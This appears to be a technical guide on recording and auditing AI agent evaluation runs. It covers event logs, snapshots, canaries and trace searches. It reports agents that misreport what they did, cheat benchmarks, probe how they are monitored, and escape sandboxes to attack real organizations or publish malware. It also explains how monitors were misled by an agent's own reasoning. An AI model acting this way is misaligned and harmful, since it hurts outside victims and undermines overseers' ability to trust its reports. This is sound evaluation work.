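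If an agent uploads the customer list to an outside server, the original list is unchanged, so a diff doesn't show the upload. A diff can help only if the sandbox includes the destination, such as a local mail server whose outbox is part of the observed state. SABench can mark a write as external because it uses logged calls. The database researchers planned to measure whether protected records ended up in the agents' output, but never built that part of the scoring.

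An agent can delete all the rows in a database table, notice the mistake and restore them before it finishes. The final diff is empty, although on a live system customers' orders might have failed for an hour. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that makes such repairs easy. It shows the agent a summary of file changes after each command and lets it return to an earlier snapshot. An evaluator would want to know about both the mistake and the repair, so the states in between need to be recorded.

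Comparing snapshots from before and after a run shows changes only in what the evaluator chose to snapshot. It misses changes at an outside provider, as in the PocketOS case, and it can miss changes on the same machine, for example when the snapshot includes files but not scheduled jobs.

The trace can fill some of these gaps. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) compared automated judges that examined the record of the agent's actions with judges that examined the resulting state. The two kinds of judge missed different harms, so counting a harm when either kind finds it catches more. Giving both sources to a single judge worked less well, because once it had an account of the run, it stopped inspecting the state. The evaluator should therefore settle the findings from the diff before adding what the trace shows.

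## Recording what happens during a run

In the disk-cleaning test, the trace contains one call for all the deletions, `python3 tidy.py`, and the diff lists the files missing at the end. Neither records what the program did in between. Suppose `tidy.py` had sent the company's file names to an outside website to check which were safe to remove, and had then deleted only old logs. The disk would have free space, the backup would be intact and the agent's report would be accurate, even though the company's file names had leaked.

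### Correct output, forbidden process

In *SINGED*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary tasks, such as redacting a document or converting a table, and three programs to choose from. All three returned the same correct output, but one was designed to also do something the task did not allow. They checked the output, and a separate record of sandbox events showed which program had run and what else it had done.

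In the original experiment, four models attempted 15 tasks, each with the bad program listed first, second or third. All 180 outputs were correct, but 27 runs had a forbidden effect, every time with the bad program at the top of the list. A larger experiment covered 20 models and 1,500 runs. The agents produced a correct output in 1,412 runs, and only 1,245 of those were free of forbidden effects. A check of the output alone therefore overstates safe success by

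$$\frac{1412 - 1245}{1500} \approx 11.1 \text{ percentage points}$$

A cleverer judge of the output would not help. Suppose a judge sees only the request, the input and the output, and calls the run unsafe with probability $p$. These three things are identical for a safe and an unsafe run, so $p$ is too. The judge is right about the unsafe run with probability $p$ and about the safe one with probability $1-p$. If both kinds of run are equally common, its accuracy is

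$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

which is no better than tossing a coin.

Xu and colleagues made the outputs match, so the outputs hide the problem by design. They measured how often agents ran the bad program, which depends on what other programs are available. Seven models never ran it in the larger experiment, but they ran it in 55 of 175 cases when it was the only program available.

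The forbidden effects across the benchmark's tasks were a network request, a write outside the output folder, a read of an unrelated file, a change to a file's metadata and the start of an unnecessary process. A before-and-after diff can catch the write, and the metadata change if the snapshot includes metadata, but it would miss the other three.

### Five kinds of record

An evaluator can fill most of this gap with five records. The costs below are rough estimates, since they depend heavily on the task.

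| Record | What it reveals | What it leaves open | Volume and effect on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process starts | Each program, its arguments and the program that started it | What the program did once it was running | Small, except when the agent compiles software |
| File events | Every creation, write, renaming and deletion, including those the agent later reversed | The contents, unless the recorder copies them | Moderate, with bursts during installations |
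| Network requests | The destination, time and size of each connection | The message itself, if it is encrypted | Small for connections, large for full contents |
| Data read | Which files and database rows the agent or its programs opened | Whether the model received or used the data | Usually the largest, and the likeliest to slow the run |
| Permission changes | New accounts, keys and access rights | Whether anyone used them | Very small |

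For a program like `tidy.py`, the process record shows the program starting, the network record shows its call to the outside website, and the file record shows each deletion. The recorder should attach a time and a process number to every event so that the evaluator can match events across the records. *Auditable Agents* (2026) treats each entry in an audit record as a partial observation of one or more steps, a sensible way to read any of these records.

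A recorder that watches only the shell can miss much of what a coding agent does. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out that coding agents have built-in tools for reading, searching and editing files, and calls to these tools never pass through the shell. Its recorder therefore also records the agent's own event stream and converts both sources to one format.

For tools that call a service, such as a mail server, the evaluator can use the service's own log to check the agent's account of what it did. *Claw-Eval* (2026) keeps the requests that each service received, with their parameters, alongside the trace and a final snapshot. If the agent says it sent one email but the mail server received two, the evaluator can see the difference.

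Records of what data was read need the most careful interpretation. *EnvOS* (2026), which audits agents that operate a computer, logs the serving of a page and its delivery to the model as separate events, and warns that neither shows that the agent understood or used the information. A program that searches a folder for large files may open a confidential letter without passing any of its text to the model. The read is still a finding if the task gave no reason to open the letter, but it is weaker evidence than the letter's text appearing in a later message.

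The most promising method for fast recording is eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, verified programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. *AgentSight* (2025) uses it to watch both an agent's network traffic and its requests to the operating system, and describes the overhead as minimal. Evaluators shouldn't assume this holds for every task, and can easily check by timing the same scripted job with the recorder on and off. A slow recorder wastes time and can also push a command past its time limit, after which the agent may try something else.

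### Events and snapshots

An evaluator can also see what happens during a run by taking snapshots more often. Suppose the evaluator copies the state of the disk-cleaning server every ten minutes, and the nightly backup is due while the agent is working. The agent switches the backup off for a while to stop it from filling the disk.

| Time | What happens | Snapshots | File events |
|---|---|---|---|
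| 02:00 | | `backup.conf` says "on" | |
| 02:03 | The agent changes the setting to "off" | | Write to `backup.conf` |
| 02:05 | The backup program starts, reads the setting and exits | | |
| 02:08 | The agent restores the original setting | | Write to `backup.conf` |
| 02:10 | | `backup.conf` says "on" | |

The contents of the file are the same in both snapshots. The company has no backup for that night, but a diff lists only changes, so it doesn't show that a backup was never created. The file's modification time could have hinted at this, but the evaluator's filters removed timestamps as noise.

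If a change lasts for a time $d$ and the snapshots come at a fixed interval $T$, the chance that one of them catches it, with random timing, is

$$P(\text{caught}) = \min\left(1, \frac{d}{T}\right)$$

The chance that a snapshot catches the five-minute change above is 50 per cent. For a file that exists for two seconds, the chance is 1 in 300, and raising it to 50 per cent would require a snapshot every four seconds.

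An event-based recorder registers both writes, however close together they are. But it shows only that somebody wrote to `backup.conf`, and the evaluator also wants to know what the file contained. Each write event can trigger a copy of that one file, which uses far fewer resources than copying the disk.

### Checking rules against intermediate states

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks*, use a similar combination in their benchmark RAS-Eval. They write each rule in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. Let $p$ mean "the forbidden folder exists". The rule that it must never exist is

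$$G\,\neg p$$

where $G$ means "at every step" and $\neg$ means "not". If a script creates the folder at step 3 and a clean-up removes it at step 5, the rule fails at step 3. A check of the final state looks only at the last step and passes the run.

The language can also express order. For the disk-cleaning test, an evaluator could write

$$G(\text{delete} \rightarrow O\,\text{verified})$$

so that the agent may delete an archive only if it has, at some earlier point or at that same step, verified a copy ($O$ means "once"). No single snapshot can settle whether the agent obeyed this rule.

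The test harness logs every tool call and result. At each of these points, small read-only programs look up only the facts that the rules mention, such as whether a file exists or contains a certain string. This turns the run into a table of true and false values, with one row per step. A standard verification program, nuXmv, then checks the table against the rules and always gives the same verdict for the same table.

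Fu and colleagues then removed evidence to see what the check would miss. They used 800 attack tasks, 200 for each of four places where an attacker might hide something harmful. The table gives the percentage of attacks that the check counted as successful against DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Location of the attack | Tool calls and every state | Tool calls and final state | Tool calls only |
|---|---|---|---|
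| Text that a tool returns | 90.0 | 89.5 | 90.0 |
| A tool's description | 90.5 | 89.5 | 91.0 |
| Code in an add-on skill | 94.5 | 20.0 | 7.0 |
| Code inside a tool | 100.0 | 96.5 | 0.0 |
| All 800 tasks | 93.8 | 73.9 | 47.0 |

The totals combine two kinds of attack with very different results. When the model reads a harmful instruction and follows it, its own tool calls show this, so watching the environment adds almost nothing to the measured rate. But tool calls show little or nothing if the harm is in code that the agent merely runs. Skill code accounts for 149 of the net total of roughly 159 attacks that the final state missed, because its effects had often disappeared by the end of the run.

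The size of the gap depends on how the team built the attacks. The team revised each one up to 18 times until the full check registered a success, so the set favours attacks that the full check can detect. The rules also cover only effects that somebody specified in advance. The harness inspects the environment only when a tool call starts or ends, so it would probably miss a file that a script creates and removes within one call. To detect unanticipated behaviour, the method also needs a general record of file events.

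### Agents' reports against file events

*Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recorded file changes from outside the agent's environment. The researchers gave 15 models a simple data-processing task in a folder that also contained an altered code module. Some ordinary ways of doing the task would run the module's untrusted code, which only wrote a marker file. Each model made six attempts, in virtual machines without a network connection. An external monitor logged every file that the agent's machine created, changed, renamed or deleted, and the researchers matched these events to the times of the agent's commands.

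The agent's final reports were a poor guide to what had happened in the trials. The untrusted code ran in 62 of the 90 trials, and in 49 of those the final report, if the agent wrote one, did not mention the problem. The other 13 reports did mention it, but in three of them the agent denied that the code had run, although the logs recorded 2, 6 and 19 executions. The agent was often aware of some risk even when it did not report the problem, since it had noted a risk in its messages in 46 of the 62 trials. It may have thought that a user who asked for a data summary would not want to hear about it. The denials could also be honest mistakes.

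The final state could also be misleading. In six trials the agent had deleted the marker by the end, and in four it had overwritten it. In another trial, an agent that never ran the code saved its own report under the marker's name, so the code appeared to have run until the researchers compared the file with the agent's commands.

This last case was the only one in which a simpler check, of only the marker file's state, disagreed with the full audit. (That check presumably followed the file during the run, since six markers were gone at the end.) So watching one file may be enough if the evaluator knows exactly which file to watch. The reason to keep a wider record is to cover files that nobody thought to watch.

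Giving a judge model an agent's closing message may also introduce errors. Fu and colleagues added a short false claim of secure completion to runs that were otherwise unchanged. A judge model that read the record changed 10.1 per cent of its security verdicts, and a judge agent that could inspect the restored environment changed 15.9 per cent. A claim of *insecure* behaviour changed almost the same percentages, so much of the change may come from inconsistent judging. This is a good reason to use the event log to settle factual questions, such as whether a program ran.

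### Harm that consists in disclosure

Some harms change nothing in the environment, even temporarily. In a joint test by the Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes, a pushy customer asks a support agent about a late laptop and for the supplier's name and prices. If the agent shares the supplier details, no record in the company's database changes, so even snapshots taken every second would miss the disclosure.

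In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues report on 12 such office tasks, none involving an outside attack on the agent. Each institute built its own version of the tools and ran three unnamed models ten times on each task, for 720 runs in all. A judge model scored each run against 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria for correctness and safety.

In Singapore's runs of the laptop task, two of the three models always met every correctness criterion, but none of their runs was fully safe. The third model was safe in all ten of its runs but correct slightly less often. Across the two sets of six tasks, the share of runs that were both fully correct and fully safe varied by model, from 16.7 to 58.3 per cent in Singapore and from 15.0 to 35.0 per cent in Korea.

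To judge a disclosure, the evaluator has to look at what the agent sent, because the agent's own account can be false. For a leaked password, Baek and colleagues' judge reads the arguments of the call that sent the email and ignores how the agent describes the email afterwards. In one refund case, an agent noted that it must not reveal the customer's internal risk flags, listed them in its message to the customer, and then reported that it had not revealed them.

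The record of data read can also show whether a criterion applies. One agent had to summarise a set of software issues without revealing their sensitive details, but it read only the titles. The judge model praised it for protecting the data. A human reviewer thought the criterion did not apply, since the agent had never seen anything it could leak. The reviewer's interpretation is better, and a log of which issues the agent opened would settle such cases automatically.

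The evaluator can see what information the agent sends by reading the tool call's arguments, as long as they are readable. If the agent runs a script that uploads a file, the evaluator needs the network record, and a planted canary makes the contents much easier to recognise.

### Keeping the recorder out of the agent's reach

An agent with administrator rights can stop a recorder on the same machine or delete its log, perhaps without intending to hide anything. The disk-cleaning agent, for example, might delete a large and growing log file to free space. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) therefore takes all its evidence from channels that the agents cannot manipulate, and loads the policy rules and other scoring material only after the run.

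For a container, the recorder can run on the host computer, whose kernel handles the container's requests. For a virtual machine, the host can log network traffic and disk writes but less about individual processes, so the evaluator may need a small recorder inside the machine that sends each event out immediately. The agent can still disable this recorder, but it can't erase events already sent, and a sudden gap in the log also counts as a finding.

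RAS-Eval does not fully meet this requirement, because its observers run in the agent's own container. Yang and colleagues ran their monitor outside, but some part of the monitoring was apparently still visible, since one of their examples of agent behaviour is reading a file-system watcher's code "to understand how completion is verified". An agent that can read the recorder's code may learn that it is in a test and what the recorder does not capture.

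Before the first run, the evaluator should log in with the agent's account and try to find, stop and alter the recorder. They should also perform one action of each recorded kind and confirm that it appears in the log. They should repeat this check during a burst of thousands of file writes, when a recorder may drop events.

### When complete recording costs too much

Recording a list of every event in a run is affordable, even though recording the full state at every step often is not. Fu and colleagues look up only the facts in their rules because capturing the full state is often prohibitively expensive, which is the usual objection to recording everything. A list of events is much smaller. If a run opens 100,000 files and each entry takes 200 bytes, the list comes to 20 megabytes, or 20 gigabytes for a thousand runs, which fits on a cheap drive. Keeping the contents as well, at 50 kilobytes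 per file, would take 5 terabytes for the thousand runs.

Checking the logs can also be quick. The formal check in RAS-Eval took about 0.3 seconds per step, or at most 7 to 11 seconds for an average run, compared with 37 to 59 seconds for a judge model and over 90 for a judging agent. These times cover reaching the verdict but not recording the run.

A good rule is to keep whatever the evaluator could not reconstruct later, and to collect the rest on a trigger.

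| Keep in every run | Add on a trigger |
|---|---|
| Tool calls and their results | A snapshot of the whole disk |
| Process starts, with arguments | A program's memory and detailed activity |
| File writes, renamings and deletions | Copies of files that the agent created and is about to delete |
| Network connections and outgoing contents | The contents of large downloads |
| Permission changes | The later use of the new account or key |
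| Reads of canaries and confidential files | Every other read |

The starting snapshot already contains the original files, so they need no extra copies. The contents of anything the agent sends out belong in the left-hand column because they are often the only evidence of a disclosure, and a sandboxed agent usually sends little.

Suitable triggers include reading a canary, writing outside the permitted folders, connecting to a new address and changing any permissions. But a trigger, like any signature check, misses behaviour its author did not foresee. It can also fire too late, after the agent has deleted a file the evaluator needed to examine. The evaluator can reduce the second problem by keeping the last few minutes of detailed records in a buffer and saving them when a trigger fires.

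RAS-Eval can also replay the recorded tool calls in a fresh environment, without calling the model again, to observe the intermediate states more closely. Fu and colleagues caution that some tools give different results the second time, so replay is better suited to files and databases than to anything that depends on the clock or a live service.

To find out what the triggers miss, the evaluator can record a random sample of runs in full, say one in twenty. If those runs contain forbidden effects that no trigger caught, the triggers need revising. The records saved from the other runs are useful too. *Overeager Coding Agents* keeps enough of each run to apply new checks later without running the agent again.

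## Looking for behaviour that no check was written for

Saved runs may contain behaviour that none of the checks covered, and the evaluator has to find it without knowing what it looks like. In July 2026, for example, a search of Anthropic's archived cybersecurity evaluations uncovered the break-ins at three organizations mentioned earlier, some of which had happened months before.

### Anthropic's search of 141,006 runs

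On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that the models in the Hugging Face incident had escaped from an isolated test environment. Two days later, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic started looking for signs that its own models had reached the internet from supposedly sealed environments. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which it thought this could have happened. On the first day it found suspicious traces and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents, involving six runs.

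The runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden information. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

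Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the partner that supplied the exercises, knew that the machines had internet access, so they had no particular reason to look for attacks on outsiders. Anthropic says that both could have reviewed the traces or network logs more thoroughly. The two victim organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the activity either. The task probably also hid the problem, because a capture-the-flag exercise should produce traces full of password guessing and stolen credentials. The only thing wrong was that the target machine belonged to an outsider.

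The search also missed an incident. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explained that the company had relied on an AI agent to search the traces and had overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while assembling material for METR, an independent evaluation organization. The runs contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

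Anthropic then searched about 481 million traces in two stages. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and selected 9.2 million traces, or 1.9 per cent, which Claude then reviewed. The scan found the four incidents again and nothing else as severe. That is reassuring about attacks over the internet, but the first stage could have filtered out traces in which an agent did something unexpected entirely inside its sandbox.

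### Canaries

A canary lets an evaluator detect an action without describing it in advance. For the disk-cleaning test, the evaluator might plant a fake access key in an old script, an invented customer in the database and an internal network address that no service uses. Each canary needs a unique value, so a match shows which one the agent touched. The idle run and the task done by hand, which reveal routine changes, will also show which canaries are triggered without an agent, for example when a backup job reads every file.

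After an alarm, somebody has to read the surrounding trace, because a program may have opened the old script without the model ever seeing the key. Logging in with the key is much more serious than opening the script.

Evaluators tend to put canaries in places they already worry about, and an agent that acts only elsewhere will not trigger them. An obvious canary, such as a file called `passwords.txt` in an otherwise tidy folder, may also lead the agent to realise that it is in a test.

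In a sandbox meant to have no internet access, any reply from a public address works like a canary, because none should arrive. Anthropic's first-stage scan used a weaker signal, the presence of a public address in a trace, which can occur without any connection. This helps explain why 9.2 million matches led to only four incidents.

### Comparison with reference runs, and grouping

If people or other agents have done the same task, their runs can serve as a reference for what it normally involves. The evaluator reduces every run to a list of actions and targets, removes from the tested agent's list whatever also occurs in the reference runs, and reads the rest. Suppose five administrators clean a disk by listing large files and deleting old logs. An agent that also opens the payroll folder will stand out, even though nobody wrote a rule about payroll. But with only five reference runs, many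 harmless habits will stand out too. People also use different tools from agents, which creates differences unrelated to conduct.

Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, combine this comparison with grouping. A language model describes each action and its apparent purpose in about twenty words, leaving out the names of files and projects. A second model converts the descriptions into lists of numbers, and a program uses these to place similar actions close together on a map. For each group of runs $g$, such as all runs by one model, it estimates the density of actions $\hat f_g(p)$ at each point $p$ and subtracts the average for the other $K-1$ groups:

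$$\Delta_g(p) = \hat f_g(p) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g' \neq g} \hat f_{g'}(p)$$

A person then reads actions from the parts of the map where the difference is large. The suggested reading order is spread across them, so the reader doesn't see many versions of the same action in a row.

The method found a previously unknown fault in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code removed from a project. One model, MiniMax-M2.5, used an unusual cluster of commands for browsing the project's history. The original code was still in that history, and the agent was copying it. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50.0 to 18.8 per cent.

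Zhong and colleagues also tried to rediscover two known kinds of cheating. One was on ImpossibleBench, whose coding tasks an agent can pass only by cheating, and the other was another case of copying from project history, on SWE-bench. They measured how many actions a reader would examine, on average, up to and including the first confirmed case:

| Reading order | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
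|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Without short descriptions | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Outliers first | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

The short descriptions matter because raw commands tend to cluster by project, but the evaluator wants them to cluster by what the agent was trying to do.

These results are impressive for behaviour that one group repeats. Cheating made up 1.1 per cent of actions on ImpossibleBench, which is why a random search needed only 91 actions to find it. Zhong and colleagues caution that behaviour that occurs in a single run may not form a visible cluster, and Mythos 5 uploaded its package in only one run. Comparing groups also loses much of its advantage if every group behaves badly equally often. The numbers measure the time to a first discovery, not how many cases a reader would miss.

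### Statistical outliers

Looking for outliers requires much less preparation. A program records each run's duration and counts its tool calls, changed files and network destinations, then lists the runs furthest from the median for that task. It can also list every folder or network address that only one run touched.

Checking which destinations the agent contacted would probably have exposed the Mythos 5 run, since the agent spent hours trying email providers and looking for a phone number so that it could register with PyPI. Checking how long the run lasted might not have helped, because other runs of such open-ended exercises may be just as long as the incident runs, for which Anthropic gives between 10 and 34 hours of active work.

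The most statistically unusual runs are often broken, as when an agent could not log in and repeated the same call 400 times. A serious mistake can also look normal, as when the disk-cleaning agent deletes fourteen files instead of thirteen. *Wink* (2026), which studies coding agents in real use, therefore combines counts of patterns such as oscillating tool use with language-model classifiers calibrated on human labels.

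The outlier method in the table looked for actions that did not fit the other groups' clusters. It did worse than random reading on SWE-bench, even though Zhong and colleagues used the correct answers to choose its settings. The method could not distinguish one-off oddities from repeated patterns, which are usually more interesting.

### Open-ended review by a language model

A language model can read every trace, which is rarely practical for people. A single trace can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models process), according to Transluce, which makes the trace-analysis tool Docent. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found it infeasible to read every trace by hand when looking for cheating, so it gave reviewer models a rubric of known risks for each benchmark. A rubric is a sensible way to count known behaviour, but it directs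 the reviewer towards what somebody has already seen.

In an open search, the evaluator gives a model the task, the authorization set and the trace, and asks it for any action the user might not expect, with its step number. Transluce describes a workflow in which a model reads each trace separately and a later step groups the answers. The evaluator then checks examples from each group against the original records, since the model may have misread a step or invented a motive.

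*Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) automates a method from the social sciences. The system labels events in the traces, groups the labels into categories and connects the categories into an overall account, continuing until further labelling adds nothing new. On six collections of traces, it recovered 73 to 91 per cent of the failure modes that people had listed, and it found others. These percentages measure agreement about kinds of failure, so a system could recover a kind from one clear example and still miss most of its instances. The stopping rule also suits common behaviour better than behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 runs.

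Models can miss an exploit even when they are shown it. Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an action in which an agent retrieved a solution from the project history, and the model described it as "a routine investigation step". It identified the problem only after they gave it a report describing the exploit.

The agent's own reasoning can also mislead the reviewer. When Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 trace, the monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the actions, too few to have caught the incident. Mythos 5 kept writing that its environment was simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent. But on the internal research model's trace, the monitor flagged the incident only because that model had noticed and described the harm. An evaluator should therefore run the review both with and without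 the agent's reasoning, and investigate a flag from either run.

As with the YARA rules, false alarms can far outnumber rare real cases. On ImpossibleBench, with the threshold set to flag 5 per cent of honest runs, GPT-5.4-mini caught 86 per cent of the cheating and GPT-4.1 caught 36 per cent. If GPT-5.4-mini had the same rates on Anthropic's 141,006 runs, it would flag about five of the six incident runs and about 7,000 harmless ones. These figures are only illustrative, because hacking exercises differ from coding tasks, but they show why a second stage is usually necessary.

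The evaluator also has to check the reviewer's judgments against those of people. AISI suggests that one annotator may be enough for an objective question, such as whether code was valid, but a subjective one, such as whether an output was harmful, may need several. Anthropic says it could not verify all of its model graders' outputs by hand. It has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in absolute rates, because a grader that is too strict in one condition will usually be too strict in the other.

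### Reading a sample by hand

People should also read some runs that no other method has flagged. The sample should be random within each task, with at least one run from every task, so that a common task doesn't crowd out the rest. Ideally, two people should read some of the same runs without seeing each other's notes, since their disagreements often reveal what the task left unclear.

Reviewers need to read a run to its end. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the agent took about 1,800 actions on its permitted target before it found the real company, so someone who skimmed the first half would have seen an ordinary exercise.

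Random reading is a poor way to find rare incidents. If six runs out of 141,006 contain one, the chance of finding at least one by reading 1,000 is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1000}{141006}\right)^6 \approx 4\%$$

Raising this to 95 per cent would take about 55,000 runs. A small sample is much better at finding behaviour that occurs in one run in ten and that the other methods missed because every agent does it or because the reviewing model labels it normal.

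### Estimating what the search missed

An evaluator can estimate how much a search misses by planting known cases among the ordinary traces. Suppose a colleague edits 40 harmless traces so that each contains a realistic bad action, and the search finds 30 of them, or 75 per cent. If the search also finds nine real cases, the evaluator might estimate that there are $9/0.75 = 12$ in total and that the search missed three.

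This assumes that the real cases are as easy to find as the planted ones. Let $u$ be the share of real cases that belong to unknown kinds, and let $r_k$ and $r_u$ be the detection rates for known and unknown kinds. The overall rate is

$$r = (1-u)\,r_k + u\,r_u$$

Planting measures only $r_k$. If half of the real cases are of unknown kinds and the search finds 10 per cent of those, the overall rate is 42.5 per cent, and nine discoveries imply about 21 cases in total. The evaluator doesn't know $u$ or $r_u$, so the estimate of three hidden cases covers only the kinds that somebody thought to plant.

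Anthropic's second scan passed a small test of this sort by finding the four known incidents again. But a scan with only a 50 per cent chance of catching each incident would still find all four about 6 per cent of the time, and Anthropic knew about the incidents when it designed the scan. The incidents also came from one partner's environments, so they were similar. Planting cases among the original 141,006 runs would not have revealed the January incident, because the mistake was in choosing which runs to search. Planted cases should therefore go into the whole archive before anyone chooses which runs to search.

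In a better test, the evaluator removes every mention of a known kind of behaviour from the rules and prompts, then checks whether the open search still finds it. The rediscoveries by Zhong and colleagues come close to this. Their search worked almost as well with two language models from 2024, which were older than the agents under study, so it is less likely that the rediscoveries depended on the models having read about the exploits in training. Even this test probably overstates how well the search finds unanticipated behaviour, since people had already found these kinds of behaviour once.

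### Finding the cause of a surprise

When the search finds something strange, the evaluator should first repeat the run unchanged from the same snapshot, as HoneyMonkey re-tested suspicious pages one at a time. A single run shows that a behaviour is possible but gives almost no idea how often it happens.

In July, for example, Anthropic reported that the internal research model stopped its attack once it realised that the target was real, and gave this as one reason for "cautious optimism". Anthropic later replayed the run many times from that point. The model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of the replays, so the original outcome may well have been lucky.

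After repeating the run, the evaluator changes one feature of the prompt, the permissions or the environment, and compares how often the behaviour occurs. Long runs are expensive to repeat in full, so Anthropic cut the trace shortly before a harmful action, edited one detail and let the model continue. Opus 4.7 had identified its target as a real company, and Anthropic tested whether it would stop if the target was more obviously real or if its lack of permission was clearer.

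| Detail added to the Opus 4.7 trace | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned or tried to get past the login |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% |
| Record showing that the business was years old | 50.0% | 16.7% |
| Banner on the site forbidding access | 20.8% | 2.1% |
| Note from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

A clear statement about permission changed the agent's behaviour, while proof that the business was real made almost no difference. The agent had apparently assumed that any machine it could reach was part of the exercise.

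Mythos 5 behaved differently. When evidence of a real system was added just before it committed to its plan, it wrote that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent. It still acted outside the sandbox in about 45 per cent of replays, about the same share as without the added evidence. What the agent wrote about its situation was therefore a poor guide to what caused its actions. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading by the original route, and in 22 per cent of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the upload.

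Permission to stop can also affect what a model does. The internal research model had lost its target because the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. When Anthropic replayed the run with an added instruction that the model could end a broken task without penalty, the model ended the task every time within four turns of finding that the target was gone. Having an impossible task and no accepted way to give up probably contributed to the original behaviour.

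These experiments need controls, because even a neutral sentence added to the research model's reasoning raised the rate of backing off from 5.5 to 14 per cent. A sentence stating that the environment was real raised it to 100 per cent. A replay also starts with everything the agent has already done. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, it stopped in 90 per cent of replays if the reminder came immediately before the next action, but in only 40 per cent if there were three turns in between. For replays of several turns, another Claude model invented the tool results, which reintroduces the errors of emulated tools.

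Starting again from the beginning avoids the inherited history. Anthropic simulated versions of the exercise using an automated auditor, a model that sets up the scenario and tries to draw out bad behaviour. Petri is the public version of this tool. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1, both later models. A fixed environment would probably produce lower rates, since the auditor pushes for misconduct. In every harmful run the agent believed, this time correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake. The comparison between models is therefore more informative than the rates.

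### Turning a discovery into a check

Once evaluators understand a behaviour, they can use a fixed check to look for it in every later run. If the behaviour leaves a distinctive string, a few lines of code are enough. For example, UK AISI describes a scanner for Inspect Scout, an open-source program for analysing traces, that searches an agent's messages for "password", "secret" and "token". If the behaviour depends on context, a model needs to apply a rubric. Transluce describes tools for refining a vague idea such as "cheating" into a procedure that a judge model can apply reliably.

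The evaluator then tests the check on labelled traces, as with any signature check, including harmless ones that look similar. The evaluator keeps the original trace as a permanent test case and runs the new check over archived traces to see whether the behaviour had occurred before.

*TraceDance* (2026) does this on a larger scale, using 20,000 sessions set aside for discovery from about 252,000 real sessions with the harnesses Claude Code and OpenClaw. One model extracted possibly undesirable behaviour, a stronger model grouped equivalent findings, and people chose 28 groups to turn into benchmarks. These included "unchanged retries after failure" and claims that tests had passed when the agent had run none. The people choosing kept only recurring behaviour that they could locate from events in the trace, so a strange one-off action would not have become a benchmark.

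Adding discoveries to an existing reviewer's prompt can lower its detection rate. Zhong and colleagues gave judge models six examples of cheating that their method had found. At a 5 per cent false alarm rate, GPT-4.1's detection rate rose from 36.3 to 43.7 per cent, but GPT-5.4-mini's fell from 86.0 to 58.0 per cent. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the examples may make a strong model focus on particular patterns at the expense of its own broader reasoning. It seems safer to put each discovery in a separate check and leave the open-ended reviewer's instructions unchanged.

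The open search has to continue because a new check covers only the behaviour that prompted it. Anthropic has since added tests based on the incidents, including an exercise whose only solution lies outside the permitted scope. Until then, it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It thinks other gaps are likely. A new model, harness or tool can also introduce behaviour absent from every earlier run, so each such change calls for another open search of fresh runs.

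## Dividing a budget between depth and number of runs

Each open search needs fresh runs, and an evaluator can afford only a limited number. The same money might pay for thousands of runs of a shallow test or a hundred runs of a deep one. To choose between them, the evaluator needs to know what each kind of run costs and how likely it is to reveal unanticipated behaviour.

### What a run costs

An evaluator pays for construction once, and for execution, recording and review with every run. Let $F$ be the cost of construction, $e$ and $r$ the costs of executing and recording one run, $v$ the cost of reviewing one, and $f$ the share of runs that somebody reviews. A budget $B$ then buys

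$$n = \frac{B - F}{e + r + f v}$$

runs.

The effort of building a test is the hardest part of the budget to predict. The iOS task in *Open-World Evaluations* took about eight person-hours to prepare, and scoring takes work too. Each of the 20 tasks in Shiven Khurdi's *No Task Fails Every Time* came with scripts to test its scoring, one that completes the task safely and others that deliberately fail or do damage. The comparison of 15 minutes for emulation with 8 hours for a real sandbox doesn't help predict this effort, because it is unclear whether those times include construction.

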